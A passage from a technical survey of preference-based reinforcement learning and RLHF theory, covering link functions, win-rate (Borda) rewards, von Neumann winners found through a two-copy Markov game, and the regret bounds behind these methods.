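Under the straight-line link, a wins more often and earns more reward. Its comparisons with s₂ involve reward differences of at most 0.3, where that link has a constant slope of 1, so its win rate is exactly one half plus the expected advantage of 0.005. Because the logistic link flattens, a very bad outcome lowers a policy's win rate less than it lowers its reward.

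The disagreement can be much larger. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a policy that earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. If raters are perfectly consistent, this policy loses 90% of comparisons to one that always earns 0.01, despite having ten times the expected reward.

Zhang and Ying (2025) calculate in *Sign-SZPO* how much higher a policy's expected reward may need to be for it to win most comparisons. One policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 20% and nothing with probability 80%. The second policy's expected reward is 1 + ε, so it is better whenever ε is positive. But it wins most comparisons only if ε exceeds 0.375 when raters always prefer the higher reward, or 0.277 when their choices follow the logistic link.

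Random outcomes can even make preferences between policies run in circles. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with perfectly consistent raters and a hidden reward for every trajectory. A well-known set of dice shows how. Suppose that each of three policies earns one of three rewards with equal probability:

- Policy A earns 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B earns 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C earns 3, 5 or 7.

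Policy A beats policy B, B beats policy C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three have an expected reward of 5. A cycle among policies is therefore not evidence against a hidden reward, but a cycle among individual responses rules one out.

Winning comparisons and earning reward are equivalent goals if the link is linear over the whole range of reward differences, as Doubler assumes. They also share the same best policy if outcomes are deterministic, because the learner can then always produce the trajectory with the highest reward, which wins at least half the time against any other. Wang and colleagues note that the optimal policy is then a von Neumann winner.

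The same argument covers a language model that can freely choose one response to each prompt. The prompts may be random, as long as both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. But if training limits how far the model can move from a reference model, the model may have to spread its probability over several responses. Choosing a policy then again means choosing between gambles, and the policy that wins comparisons most often may not have the highest average reward.

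Xu and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that a policy whose value is higher than another's by Δ beats it with probability at least ½ + C₀Δ, for some positive constant C₀. Their algorithm can then work backwards from the last step, comparing trajectories to find the best action in each state, without knowing the link function. If it can start from any state in a simulator, and preferences between policies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, it needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The corrected example violates the assumption under the logistic link, because the worse action wins more often.

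### What a learner can guarantee without the link

Zhang and Ying replace that assumption with a different question for the raters. Instead of comparing two trajectories, raters compare two batches of D trajectories and choose the batch with the higher average reward. Their algorithm, Sign-SZPO, repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and new policies to produce N pairs of batches, and ask raters to compare each pair.
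3. If the new policy wins the majority vote, move the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, move them in the opposite direction.

The algorithm only needs to know which policy has the higher value, not by how much, so it never has to invert the link function. Using batches makes the majority vote more reliable because the average reward of a large batch is close to the policy's expected reward. In the corrected example, batches of two are enough in principle. Under the logistic link, a's batch now beats b's 49.7% of the time, while under the straight-line link it still wins 50.5% of the time, so the majority favours the better action in each case, b under the first link and a under the second. However, it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to tell these win rates apart.

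Zhang and Ying prove that Sign-SZPO approaches a stationary policy, one that no small change to the parameters would improve at a noticeable rate. Such a policy may be far from the best one. The remaining error has three parts, which shrink respectively as the number of updates, the number of comparisons per update, and the batch size D grow. The bound on the batch-size part is proportional to 1/D^(1/4), so halving it requires batches 16 times as large. This is a serious limit for human raters, who would have to judge the average quality of many trajectories at once.

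Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on simulated robots against ZPG, a similar algorithm that assumes a logistic link. When they switched the simulated raters from a logistic to a linear link, ZPG's average return on a running task fell from 1,734 to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO's fell from 1,589 to 1,542. These tests used single trajectories instead of batches, in environments with little randomness, where a policy that wins more comparisons is also likely to have a higher average return. Sign-SZPO also did well in a small grid world with random movements.

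With a fixed dataset, a learner can instead use comparisons among many different responses. Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the reward up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, even if the link function is unknown.

Suppose two rewards explain the same win rates under different increasing links. Then some increasing function m converts each reward difference under the first reward into the corresponding difference under the second. Under either reward, the difference between the first and third of any three responses is the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) whenever u and v are two such consecutive differences under the first reward. With only three outcomes, as in Wang and colleagues' example, many curved functions satisfy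 this. If the differences fill a whole interval, only a straight line through zero does, so the second reward is a rescaled version of the first.

Even one more outcome can help distinguish the links. Suppose a fourth outcome beats s₂ 60% of the time. Then s₁ should beat the fourth outcome 60.9% of the time under the logistic link and 60.0% of the time under the straight-line link. Other links might still fit all four outcomes, but each new outcome narrows the set of links that fit.

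The unknown scale does not affect Kallus's objective, which maximises expected reward within a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from a reference model. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy within that limit unchanged. The scale would matter under the more common objective, which penalises movement from the reference model with a fixed weight, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that weight.

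Kallus proposes three learning methods, including OSPO. Each candidate policy implies a reward, since the optimal policy raises the probability of a response more when its reward is higher. OSPO calculates the implied reward difference for each pair of responses, estimates from the data how the win rate varies with that difference, and selects the policy for which these estimates best predict the raters' choices. If the policy class is not too complex and a stronger version of the identification condition holds, the policy's error after n comparisons shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses, DPO performed worse as the true link moved away from the logistic curve, while OSPO achieved the highest average reward throughout.

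These results assume that the same link function applies to every prompt. If raters notice spelling mistakes more reliably than medical errors of the same importance, equal win rates on two prompts no longer imply equal differences in reward, and Kallus's theorem does not apply.

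## The probability of beating a fixed opponent as a reward

Recovering a hidden reward requires assumptions about the link function, and no reward exists to recover when preferences among responses run in circles. A learner can avoid both problems by using the win rate itself as the reward. Fix an opponent policy μ, and define the reward of a response y as

r_μ(y) = the average of P(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ drawn from μ,

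where a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, worth ½. This win-rate reward exists for any preference function and always lies between 0 and 1. The expected reward of a policy is exactly its probability of beating μ. A policy within ε of the highest expected reward is therefore within ε of the highest win rate against μ, so errors do not grow when the solution is translated back.

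### The Borda score

Voting theorists call this quantity the Borda score. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total by the maximum possible gives the probability that a random voter prefers that candidate to a random rival. The win-rate reward generalises this by letting some rivals appear more often than others.

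*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) describes the corresponding reduction for dueling bandits. As in Doubler, an ordinary bandit algorithm treats wins as rewards, but the opponent is always another arm chosen at random. The algorithm searches for the arm with the highest Borda score rather than the highest hidden utility, so it does not need Doubler's linear link.

The reduction ignores which opponent the arm faced, which can waste comparisons. Suppose the two best of n arms have the same win rates except against one opponent, where they differ by ε. Averaging over all opponents shrinks the difference to about ε/n, so a bandit algorithm needs on the order of n²/ε² comparisons to detect it. Jamieson and colleagues show that a learner that knew the pattern of win rates in advance, though not which arm was which, could find the best arm with about n log n comparisons.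 They also prove that without such knowledge no algorithm can do much better than the reduction.

In problems with several steps, the same definition applies to whole trajectories, and the learner receives one reward per episode. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) instead defines a reward for every step by comparing the chosen action with a uniformly random action in the same state. Such rewards are easier to learn from, but the policy that maximises their total may not be the one whose trajectories win most often.

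### How it relates to ordinary reward-based training

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place the win-rate reward and the standard RLHF objective in one family. Their learner maximises

the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − β × (the distance of π from a reference policy),

where y comes from the learner's policy π, y′ comes from the fixed opponent μ, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

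If Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), the objective reduces to ordinary reward-based training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect the best policy. Standard RLHF is therefore already a contest with a fixed opponent, as Gupta, Fisch and colleagues also note in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025).

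If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective uses the win-rate reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call their method for optimising this objective Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The choice of Ψ matters most when preferences are nearly unanimous, because log-odds have no upper limit. Suppose raters always prefer the first of two responses, and both the opponent and the reference policy choose between them at random. The log-odds are infinite, so the best policy always gives the first response, however heavy the KL penalty. The win-rate rewards are only 0.75 and 0.25, so the best policy still depends on the penalty, giving the first response 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1.

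Under Bradley–Terry, the win-rate reward ranks single responses exactly as the hidden reward does. The proof takes two lines:

- By definition, r_μ(y) is the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over y′ drawn from μ.
- For every y′, this probability increases with r(y), so the average does too.

The argument holds for every opponent and every strictly increasing link. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, likewise prove that under Bradley–Terry a single policy maximises the win rate against every opponent. But the win rate and the expected reward can rank policies differently when those policies must randomise between responses, as with the two medical treatments.

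Even if no hidden reward exists, a fitted reward can rank responses by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) considers a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response, fitted to unlimited comparisons in which both responses are drawn independently from the data policy μ. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, r_μ(y). The predicted rate increases with the fitted reward, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their actual win rates, or Borda scores. In this idealised case, developers who train a conventional reward model on inconsistent preferences are therefore already ranking responses by how often they beat the data policy.

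One experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues appears to conflict with this result. Three responses form a cycle: y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time. A fourth response, y₄, beats each of them 75% of the time. They report that IPO favoured y₄ but that DPO, which is equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward, favoured y₁. However, if every pair is equally common, y₄ has a win rate of 0.69 and y₁ has 0.50, so a fully trained DPO policy should also favour y₄. The difference probably comes from how they sampled the data or trained the policy.

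### What fixed data can guarantee

The win-rate reward has its largest advantage when the learner has only a fixed dataset. Suppose each record contains two responses, y and y′, drawn independently from the data policy π_ref, and a label I that is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Let r_ref be the win-rate reward with π_ref as the opponent. Given y and y′, I is 1 with probability P(y ≻ y′). Since y′ is a random draw from the opponent, the average of I for a given y is r_ref(y), so each label is an unbiased sample of the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this fact to justify IPO's training loss.

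A guarantee for general preferences then follows from a short derivation:

1. Delete y′ from every record. What remains is an ordinary dataset of responses with noisy rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound. By Jiang and Xie's argument, it falls short of the best one by no more than the uncertainty about the best one.

As with ordinary rewards, the shortfall shrinks roughly as √(C/n), where n is the number of records and the best response makes up a fraction 1/C of them. Any pessimistic algorithm for ordinary rewards that tolerates noisy labels keeps its guarantee with win-rate rewards, even if that guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. For example, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses a rule that subtracts a penalty proportional to √(C(π) − 1) from a policy's estimated reward, where C(π) measures how poorly the data cover π. The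 rule could use win-rate rewards without modification.

The derivation does not assume a hidden reward, a known link function or transitive preferences. The data cover the opponent because the opponent generated them. In contrast, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a von Neumann winner under general preferences.

Without a link to invert, lopsided comparisons no longer require exponentially many labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 labels are enough to estimate any win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But this is partly because the win rate gives little weight to differences between very good responses. In Li and Yan's example, picking the second-best response instead of the best barely lowers the win rate against the worst response, but it lowers the reward by 2. To guarantee a high hidden reward, we would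 still have to convert win rates into rewards, and the slope of the link would matter again.

If curators pair each response with one of similar quality, strong responses face stronger opponents than weak ones do, so their labels no longer measure win rates against the same policy. Training a learner to beat some other policy μ requires either collecting comparisons with responses from μ or reweighting the existing ones, and reweighting works only if the data cover both μ and the learner's target.

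Using the win-rate reward alone does not make a method pessimistic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy is uniform over three responses but the data contain only two of them. IPO's loss determines the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but does not constrain the probability of the third. A pessimistic learner would assign the third response's win rate a lower bound of 0 and avoid that response.

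*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a given policy's win rate against the reference policy from fixed data. The estimate combines a learned preference model with a reweighting of the recorded labels, which makes it less sensitive to errors in either. The preference model does not have to be Bradley–Terry.

### Two examples of what the reward selects

The policy that beats the data policy most often may lose badly to other policies. Suppose there are three responses, where a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The data policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

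| Response | Against a (50%) | Against b (30%) | Against c (20%) | Win-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The learner chooses c, even though c always loses to b, because c beats a, and a makes up half of the opponent's responses. If the probabilities of a, b and c were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the learner would choose a, and if they were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it would choose b.

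Collecting new data from the improved policy would not settle the matter. Against an opponent that always answers c, the best response is b, then a, then c again. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the same problem in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where improving against one opponent can mean getting worse against another. (Swamy and colleagues use the win rate against the learner's own current policy as the reward, and their guarantee applies to the average of all the policies along the way.)

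The win-rate reward can also pass over a response that beats every other. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ and y₃ 51% of the time each, while y₂ always beats y₃. There is no cycle here. If the opponent chooses uniformly, the rewards are:

- r_μ(y₁) = (0.50 + 0.51 + 0.51)/3 ≈ 0.507
- r_μ(y₂) = (0.49 + 0.50 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.663

The learner chooses y₂, even though raters slightly prefer y₁ to y₂. Response y₁ would have a higher reward than y₂ only if y₃ made up less than 2% of the opponent's responses.

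Balduzzi and colleagues' work makes it possible to say what information the reduction loses. They prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part, which is a difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for every player. On the signed scale ℓ = 2P − 1, this means

ℓ(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) + g(a, b),

where the average of g(a, b) over b drawn from μ is zero for every a. Averaging both sides over b shows that the rating f(a) is 2r_μ(a) − 1, up to a constant. The win-rate reward therefore keeps the transitive part and discards g. In the deterministic cycle, the ratings of b and c are −0.3 and 0.2, which would suggest a score of −0.5 for b against c. The true score is 1, so the discarded part is 1.5. A different opponent would divide the same preferences into different parts.

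The offline guarantee therefore still holds after the reduction, but it is only for a high win rate against one fixed opponent. Whether that is a good goal depends on why the learner wants to beat that opponent.

### The case for a fixed opponent

If the opponent is the current version of a system, the goal matches what a developer wants, which is a new version that is better than the old one. This baseline stays fixed during training, and its own score is known in advance because any policy beats itself exactly half the time. If a new policy wins 600 of 1,000 fresh comparisons with the baseline, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that its true win rate is above 56%. A test against a single opponent cannot show that a policy is a von Neumann winner, because that claim concerns every possible opponent.

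*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to decide how strongly to optimise. In Best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a scoring function selects one. When N is large, a response can be selected because of errors in the scoring function, and in tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy could rise and then fall as N increased. The method chooses the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over the original model, and keeps the original model if no bound is positive. With enough data, the result is therefore no worse than the original model with high probability.

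Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a win rate satisfies two conditions for evaluating a policy, apart from versions that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, the evaluation must increase with the probability of winning. It must also weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. The theorem takes the opponent as given, so it does not help to choose one. They also find that methods that optimise win rates directly perform worse in practice than the theory suggests, because the optimisation is difficult.

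Passing over y₁ in the second example is not clearly a mistake either. Jamieson and colleagues use a larger version of this example to argue for the Borda winner. If the options were T-shirt designs, one that almost everyone prefers to nearly all the others would seem a better choice than one that barely wins each comparison. The Borda winner is also a safer choice with limited data, because measuring a 51% win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, and a small error could reverse the result.

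In practice, the choice of goal may make little difference. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) used the same preference model to compare ways of selecting among responses sampled from a language model. On all three datasets, selecting the response with the highest Borda score won about as often as methods based on the game-theoretic equilibrium. But the study measured win rates against responses that people had preferred, which is a fixed opponent, so it could not show whether some other policy would beat the Borda choice more often.

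### The case against it

The main objection is that the result depends on how often the data policy generates each response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users. One group assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, against 4.5 for the first. If the third response makes up 2% of the data and the other two are equally common, the second response also has the highest Borda score. If the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response has the highest Borda score instead. The users' rewards are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same shares would not correct the result.

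Language models make this problem worse because they often express one answer in many ways. In the deterministic cycle, adding paraphrases of response a would raise the reward of c, which beats all of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies are easy to remove but near-duplicates are harder to handle. The number of variants may depend more on how the developers sampled and filtered the responses than on what raters want.

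The Borda score may also favour bland responses. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, by 50.2% to 49.9%. They also beat both short and long ones about 50.3% of the time, which makes them the von Neumann winner too, so the problem is not specific to fixed opponents. It arises because comparisons carry limited information about how strongly each group cares.

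In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger k means more consistent choices. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2. At k = 5, users choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and the exact bound is 2.5.

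The von Neumann winner matches this lower bound. The distortion of the Borda rule is at least about k for large k, and at most on the order of k². Choosing a response by its win rate against a fixed opponent can therefore lose about twice as much average utility as the von Neumann winner in the worst case, and possibly more, although the loss stays bounded however many responses there are. When the policy must stay close to a reference model, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with k, and if the two responses in each comparison are not independent draws, no bound depending only on k exists.

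## The von Neumann winner as the equilibrium of a two-copy game

When a learner trains against a fixed opponent, the result depends on the opponent. A von Neumann winner avoids this problem because it wins at least half the time against every policy. To find one, Wang and colleagues set up a game between two players who act in separate copies of the same environment, and solve it with existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

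### Why a winner always exists

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a rater prefers a trajectory from policy π to an independent trajectory from policy π′. One player chooses π to make this probability high, and the other chooses π′ to make it low. The game is zero-sum when the first player receives ℓ = 2P − 1 and the second receives −ℓ.

Suppose the first player chooses the policy with the best worst case, and let V be the win rate that this policy guarantees. A short argument shows that V is one half:

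1. Both players have the same options, so the second player can also guarantee itself a win rate of V, but no more. It can therefore hold the first player to 1 − V, but no lower.
2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest rate to which the second player can hold it.
3. Therefore V = 1 − V, so V = ½.

A policy that guarantees V is a von Neumann winner. The minimax theorem applies if each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses. Randomising is essential because in a cycle every response loses to some other response.

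The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from being a winner. On the signed scale, it is the highest payoff any policy gets against π minus the lowest payoff π gets against any policy. By symmetry, this is twice the largest margin by which any opponent beats π. If π's lowest win rate against any opponent is 45%, it loses to that opponent by a margin of 0.1 and has a duality gap of 0.2. Wang and colleagues define the gap with win probabilities instead, which makes it half as large. Their "ε-approximate" winner wins at least ½ − ε/2 of the time against every policy.

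### A cycle with unequal strengths

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, 25% rank them b, c, a, and 35% rank them c, a, b. Raters then prefer a to b 75% of the time, b to c 65% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. On the signed scale, the margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A policy that ties with each response also ties with every mixture of them, so it is a von Neumann winner. If it gives the responses with probabilities w_a, w_b and w_c, it must satisfy three equations:

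- Against a: 0.2w_c − 0.5w_b = 0
- Against b: 0.5w_a − 0.3w_c = 0
- Against c: 0.3w_b − 0.2w_a = 0

The solution is 30% for a, 20% for b and 50% for c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response c has the highest probability, even though its only win is the narrowest, because it is the only response that beats a. An opponent would otherwise gain by choosing a often, since a beats b by so much.

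| Policy | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 75% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Always c | 60% | 35% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Each response equally often | 45% | 53% | 52% | 0.2 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Response a has the highest Borda score, winning 55% of the time against a uniform opponent, but it loses to c. The von Neumann winner never loses on average, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against a system that always answers b, it wins only half the time, while a wins 75% of the time.

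### From voting theory to dueling bandits

The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Wang and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984), and note that social choice theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced the name "von Neumann winner" and applied the idea to dueling bandits. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same equilibrium to combine a population's preferences when they are cyclic.

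If one response beats all the others, always giving that response is the only von Neumann winner. In the earlier example where y₁ narrowly beat both alternatives, the winner is therefore y₁, not the Borda winner y₂.

Dudík and colleagues point out that copies of a response can change the Borda winner but not the von Neumann winner. In the cycle above, four identical copies of a would make c the Borda winner, while in the von Neumann winner the copies would simply share a's 30%. This matters for policies too, since a large set may contain many that behave identically. Wang and colleagues report that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying two consistency conditions. One, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the combined group would choose it too.

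Dudík and colleagues also extend the definition to decisions that depend on context, such as what a search engine knows about its user. They treat each policy as a single option in a much larger game, where the payoff is the average result over contexts. The winner is then a probability distribution over policies. To learn one, they run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, as in Ailon and colleagues' Sparring. The algorithm is designed for rewards that an adversary can change, so its regret bound holds even as the other copy learns. Its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, which is impractical for large sets. Two alternatives need only logarithmic time and memory, but they assume access to a procedure that solves classification problems over the policy set.

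### Two copies of one environment

In a problem with several steps, treating every policy as a separate option ignores the structure of the environment. Wang and colleagues instead model the contest as a Markov game, which is an MDP with more than one player. Its state (s, s′) contains one state from each of two copies of the environment. At every step, each player chooses an action in its own copy, and that copy moves to a new state with the original transition probabilities. Only the payoff connects the two copies. If they produce trajectories τ and τ′, the first player receives P(τ ≻ τ′) and the second receives 1 − P(τ ≻ τ′).

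Each player can base its actions only on the states and actions in its own copy. Standard algorithms for Markov games let both players see the whole state, so the resulting policy might depend on the opponent's behaviour, but there is no opponent when the policy is deployed.

For example, suppose an assistant's possible answers form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and users sometimes add a detail before they want an answer. Without the restriction, a player who answered later than its opponent could see the opponent's answer and choose the one that beats it. That player would always win, but its rule would be useless in a real conversation. With the restriction, it has to choose without knowing the opponent's answer, as a deployed assistant would.

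The restriction also makes each player's set of policies identical to the set of policies in the original environment. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 11 relies on this. It concerns an equilibrium (μ*, ν*), a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy, and concludes that μ* and ν* are both von Neumann winners. The proof follows from what happens if one player copies the other:

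1. If the first player switched to ν*, both players would use the same policy and each would win half the time. The switch cannot help the first player, so P(μ* ≻ ν*) ≥ ½.
2. If the second player switched to μ*, each would again win half the time. The switch cannot help the second player, so P(μ* ≻ ν*) ≤ ½.
3. The equilibrium win rate is therefore exactly ½. No change by the second player can lower it, so μ* wins at least half the time against every policy. No change by the first player can raise it, so the same is true of ν*.

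The proposition does not assume a hidden reward, a link function or transitive preferences. Unlike the win-rate reward, it leads to a problem with two learners, which requires an algorithm that can find the equilibrium.

### When raters judge only the final state

If raters judge a kitchen robot only by the state of the kitchen at the end of the episode, each player can use an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown and an adversary can change the reward function in every episode. The learner's regret is how much less reward it received over K episodes than the best fixed policy would have received with the same reward functions.

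In the two-copy game, each player acts as the other's adversary. A final state's reward is the probability that it beats the opponent's final state, which changes whenever the opponent changes its policy. Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 4 runs two adversarial-MDP learners, repeating the following steps K times:

1. Each learner chooses a policy and runs it in its own copy of the environment. (In practice, this can mean running the same environment twice.)
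2. A rater compares the two final states. Let y be 1 if the rater prefers the first learner's state, and 0 otherwise.
3. The first learner receives y as the reward for its last action, and the second learner receives 1 − y. All earlier actions receive a reward of zero.

The algorithm outputs a mixture that selects one of the first learner's K policies uniformly at random. Since the game is symmetric, a single learner can also play both sides, as in Swamy and colleagues' self-play method.

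The final-state assumption matters because these learners need a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A designer can always satisfy the assumption by storing the whole history in the state. Conversations already satisfy it, because the final state of a conversation is the complete text. But the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of an episode, which makes guarantees for small environments useless.

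Others have made the same assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) lists work by Gilbert and coauthors from 2015 and 2016 that also compares only final states. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the assumption to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps. Raters compare the finished images, and the method treats each comparison as a preference between the full sequences of steps that produced them.

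### Adding the two regrets

Theorem 12 turns a regret bound for the adversarial-MDP algorithm into a bound on the duality gap. Let π_k and π′_k be the learners' policies in episode k, and suppose that each learner's regret is at most R. For any policy π, the two regret bounds give:

- Σ P(π_k ≻ π′_k) ≥ Σ P(π ≻ π′_k) − R
- Σ [1 − P(π_k ≻ π′_k)] ≥ Σ [1 − P(π_k ≻ π)] − R

Each sum runs over all K episodes, and the policy π need not be the same in both lines. Adding the inequalities removes the learners' actual win rates, because their left-hand sides add up to K. Let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the first learner's policies and π̄′ that of the second. Dividing by K and rearranging gives

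max P(π ≻ π̄′) − min P(π̄ ≻ π) ≤ 2R/K,

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies π. The maximum is at least ½, since any policy wins half the time against itself. So π̄ wins at least a fraction ½ − 2R/K of the time against every policy. If the average regret per episode is 0.01, for example, π̄ has a win rate of at least 48% against any opponent.

On Wang and colleagues' scale, the duality gap of π̄ is at most 4R/K. If R = βK^(1−c) for some constants β and c, the gap is at most ε after (4β/ε)^(1/c) episodes. If each learner's regret bound fails with probability at most δ, the bound on the gap fails with probability at most 2δ.

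The usual definition of regret compares the learner only with Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step. This is sufficient because the payoff depends only on how often each final state occurs, and for any policy that uses the full history, some Markov policy produces the same frequencies. This argument fails for preferences over whole trajectories.

### How many comparisons the game requires

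For environments with S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues use a 2019 algorithm by Chi Jin, Tiancheng Jin and coauthors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret over K episodes of H steps is √(S²AH³K), so finding an ε-approximate winner takes S²AH³/ε² episodes. By this formula, guaranteeing a win rate of at least 45% against every policy would take about 200 million episodes in an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode.

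Each of those episodes also needs a rater's judgment, because Algorithm 4, unlike P2R, does not use earlier answers to label new trajectories. A learned preference model could replace the raters, but its errors would change the game's payoffs.

Later work on adversarial MDPs has not removed the S² from this setting. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reduces the regret to √(H³SAK), where S counts the states at all steps, but its learner must see the complete reward function after each episode, while the learner in Algorithm 4 sees only one comparison. A preference model could in principle supply the missing rewards by comparing every possible final state with the opponent's, but the bound also assumes that the adversary fixes all rewards in advance.

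In large environments, a learner must generalise between states. In a linear MDP, d known features describe each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in these features. The win-rate reward in Algorithm 4 satisfies the reward condition automatically, because the expected reward of the last action is an average over the next state, whose probabilities are already linear in the features.

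Wang and colleagues combine their reduction with a 2023 algorithm by Sherman, Koren and Mansour that has regret dH²K^(6/7) over K episodes. Theorem 12 then gives a bound of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes. With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is 10²⁸ episodes, so the result shows only that a polynomial bound exists.

Regret bounds for adversarial linear MDPs have since improved considerably. The last two columns of the table apply Theorem 12's formula to each rate.

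| Year | Regret grows as | Episodes grow as | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | K^(14/15) | 1/ε¹⁵ | 32,768 times |
| 2023 | K^(8/9) | 1/ε⁹ | 512 times |
| 2023 | K^(6/7) | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |
| 2023 | K^(3/4) | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| 2026 | √K | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The K^(3/4) rate comes from *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2023), which also achieves √K regret with an algorithm too slow to run on large problems. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret. Its bound is d⁵H^(9/2)√K, which would mean d¹⁰H⁹/ε² episodes, or 10²¹ in the same example.

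However, Theorem 12 does not directly apply to the new algorithm. The theorem requires a regret bound that holds with high probability, while the new bound is for expected regret. The new bound also assumes that the adversary fixes every reward function before learning begins, but the opponent in Algorithm 4 adapts to the results of earlier episodes, which depend on what the learner did. A version of the bound for adaptive adversaries would close this gap.

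### The output is a mixture of policies

Theorem 12's guarantee applies to the mixture π̄, not to the learner's last policy. When preferences are cyclic, the learners can keep changing their policies in response to each other, so the last policy may lose badly to some opponent even when π̄ is close to a winner. Using π̄ requires storing all K policies, picking one at random at the start of an episode, and following it to the end.

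Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state would give a different result from mixing the policies. Suppose one policy always reaches a certain state and turns left there, while another reaches it 10% of the time and turns right. In an equal mixture of the two, 91% of visits to that state end in a left turn. A policy that averaged the action probabilities would turn left on half of its visits there.

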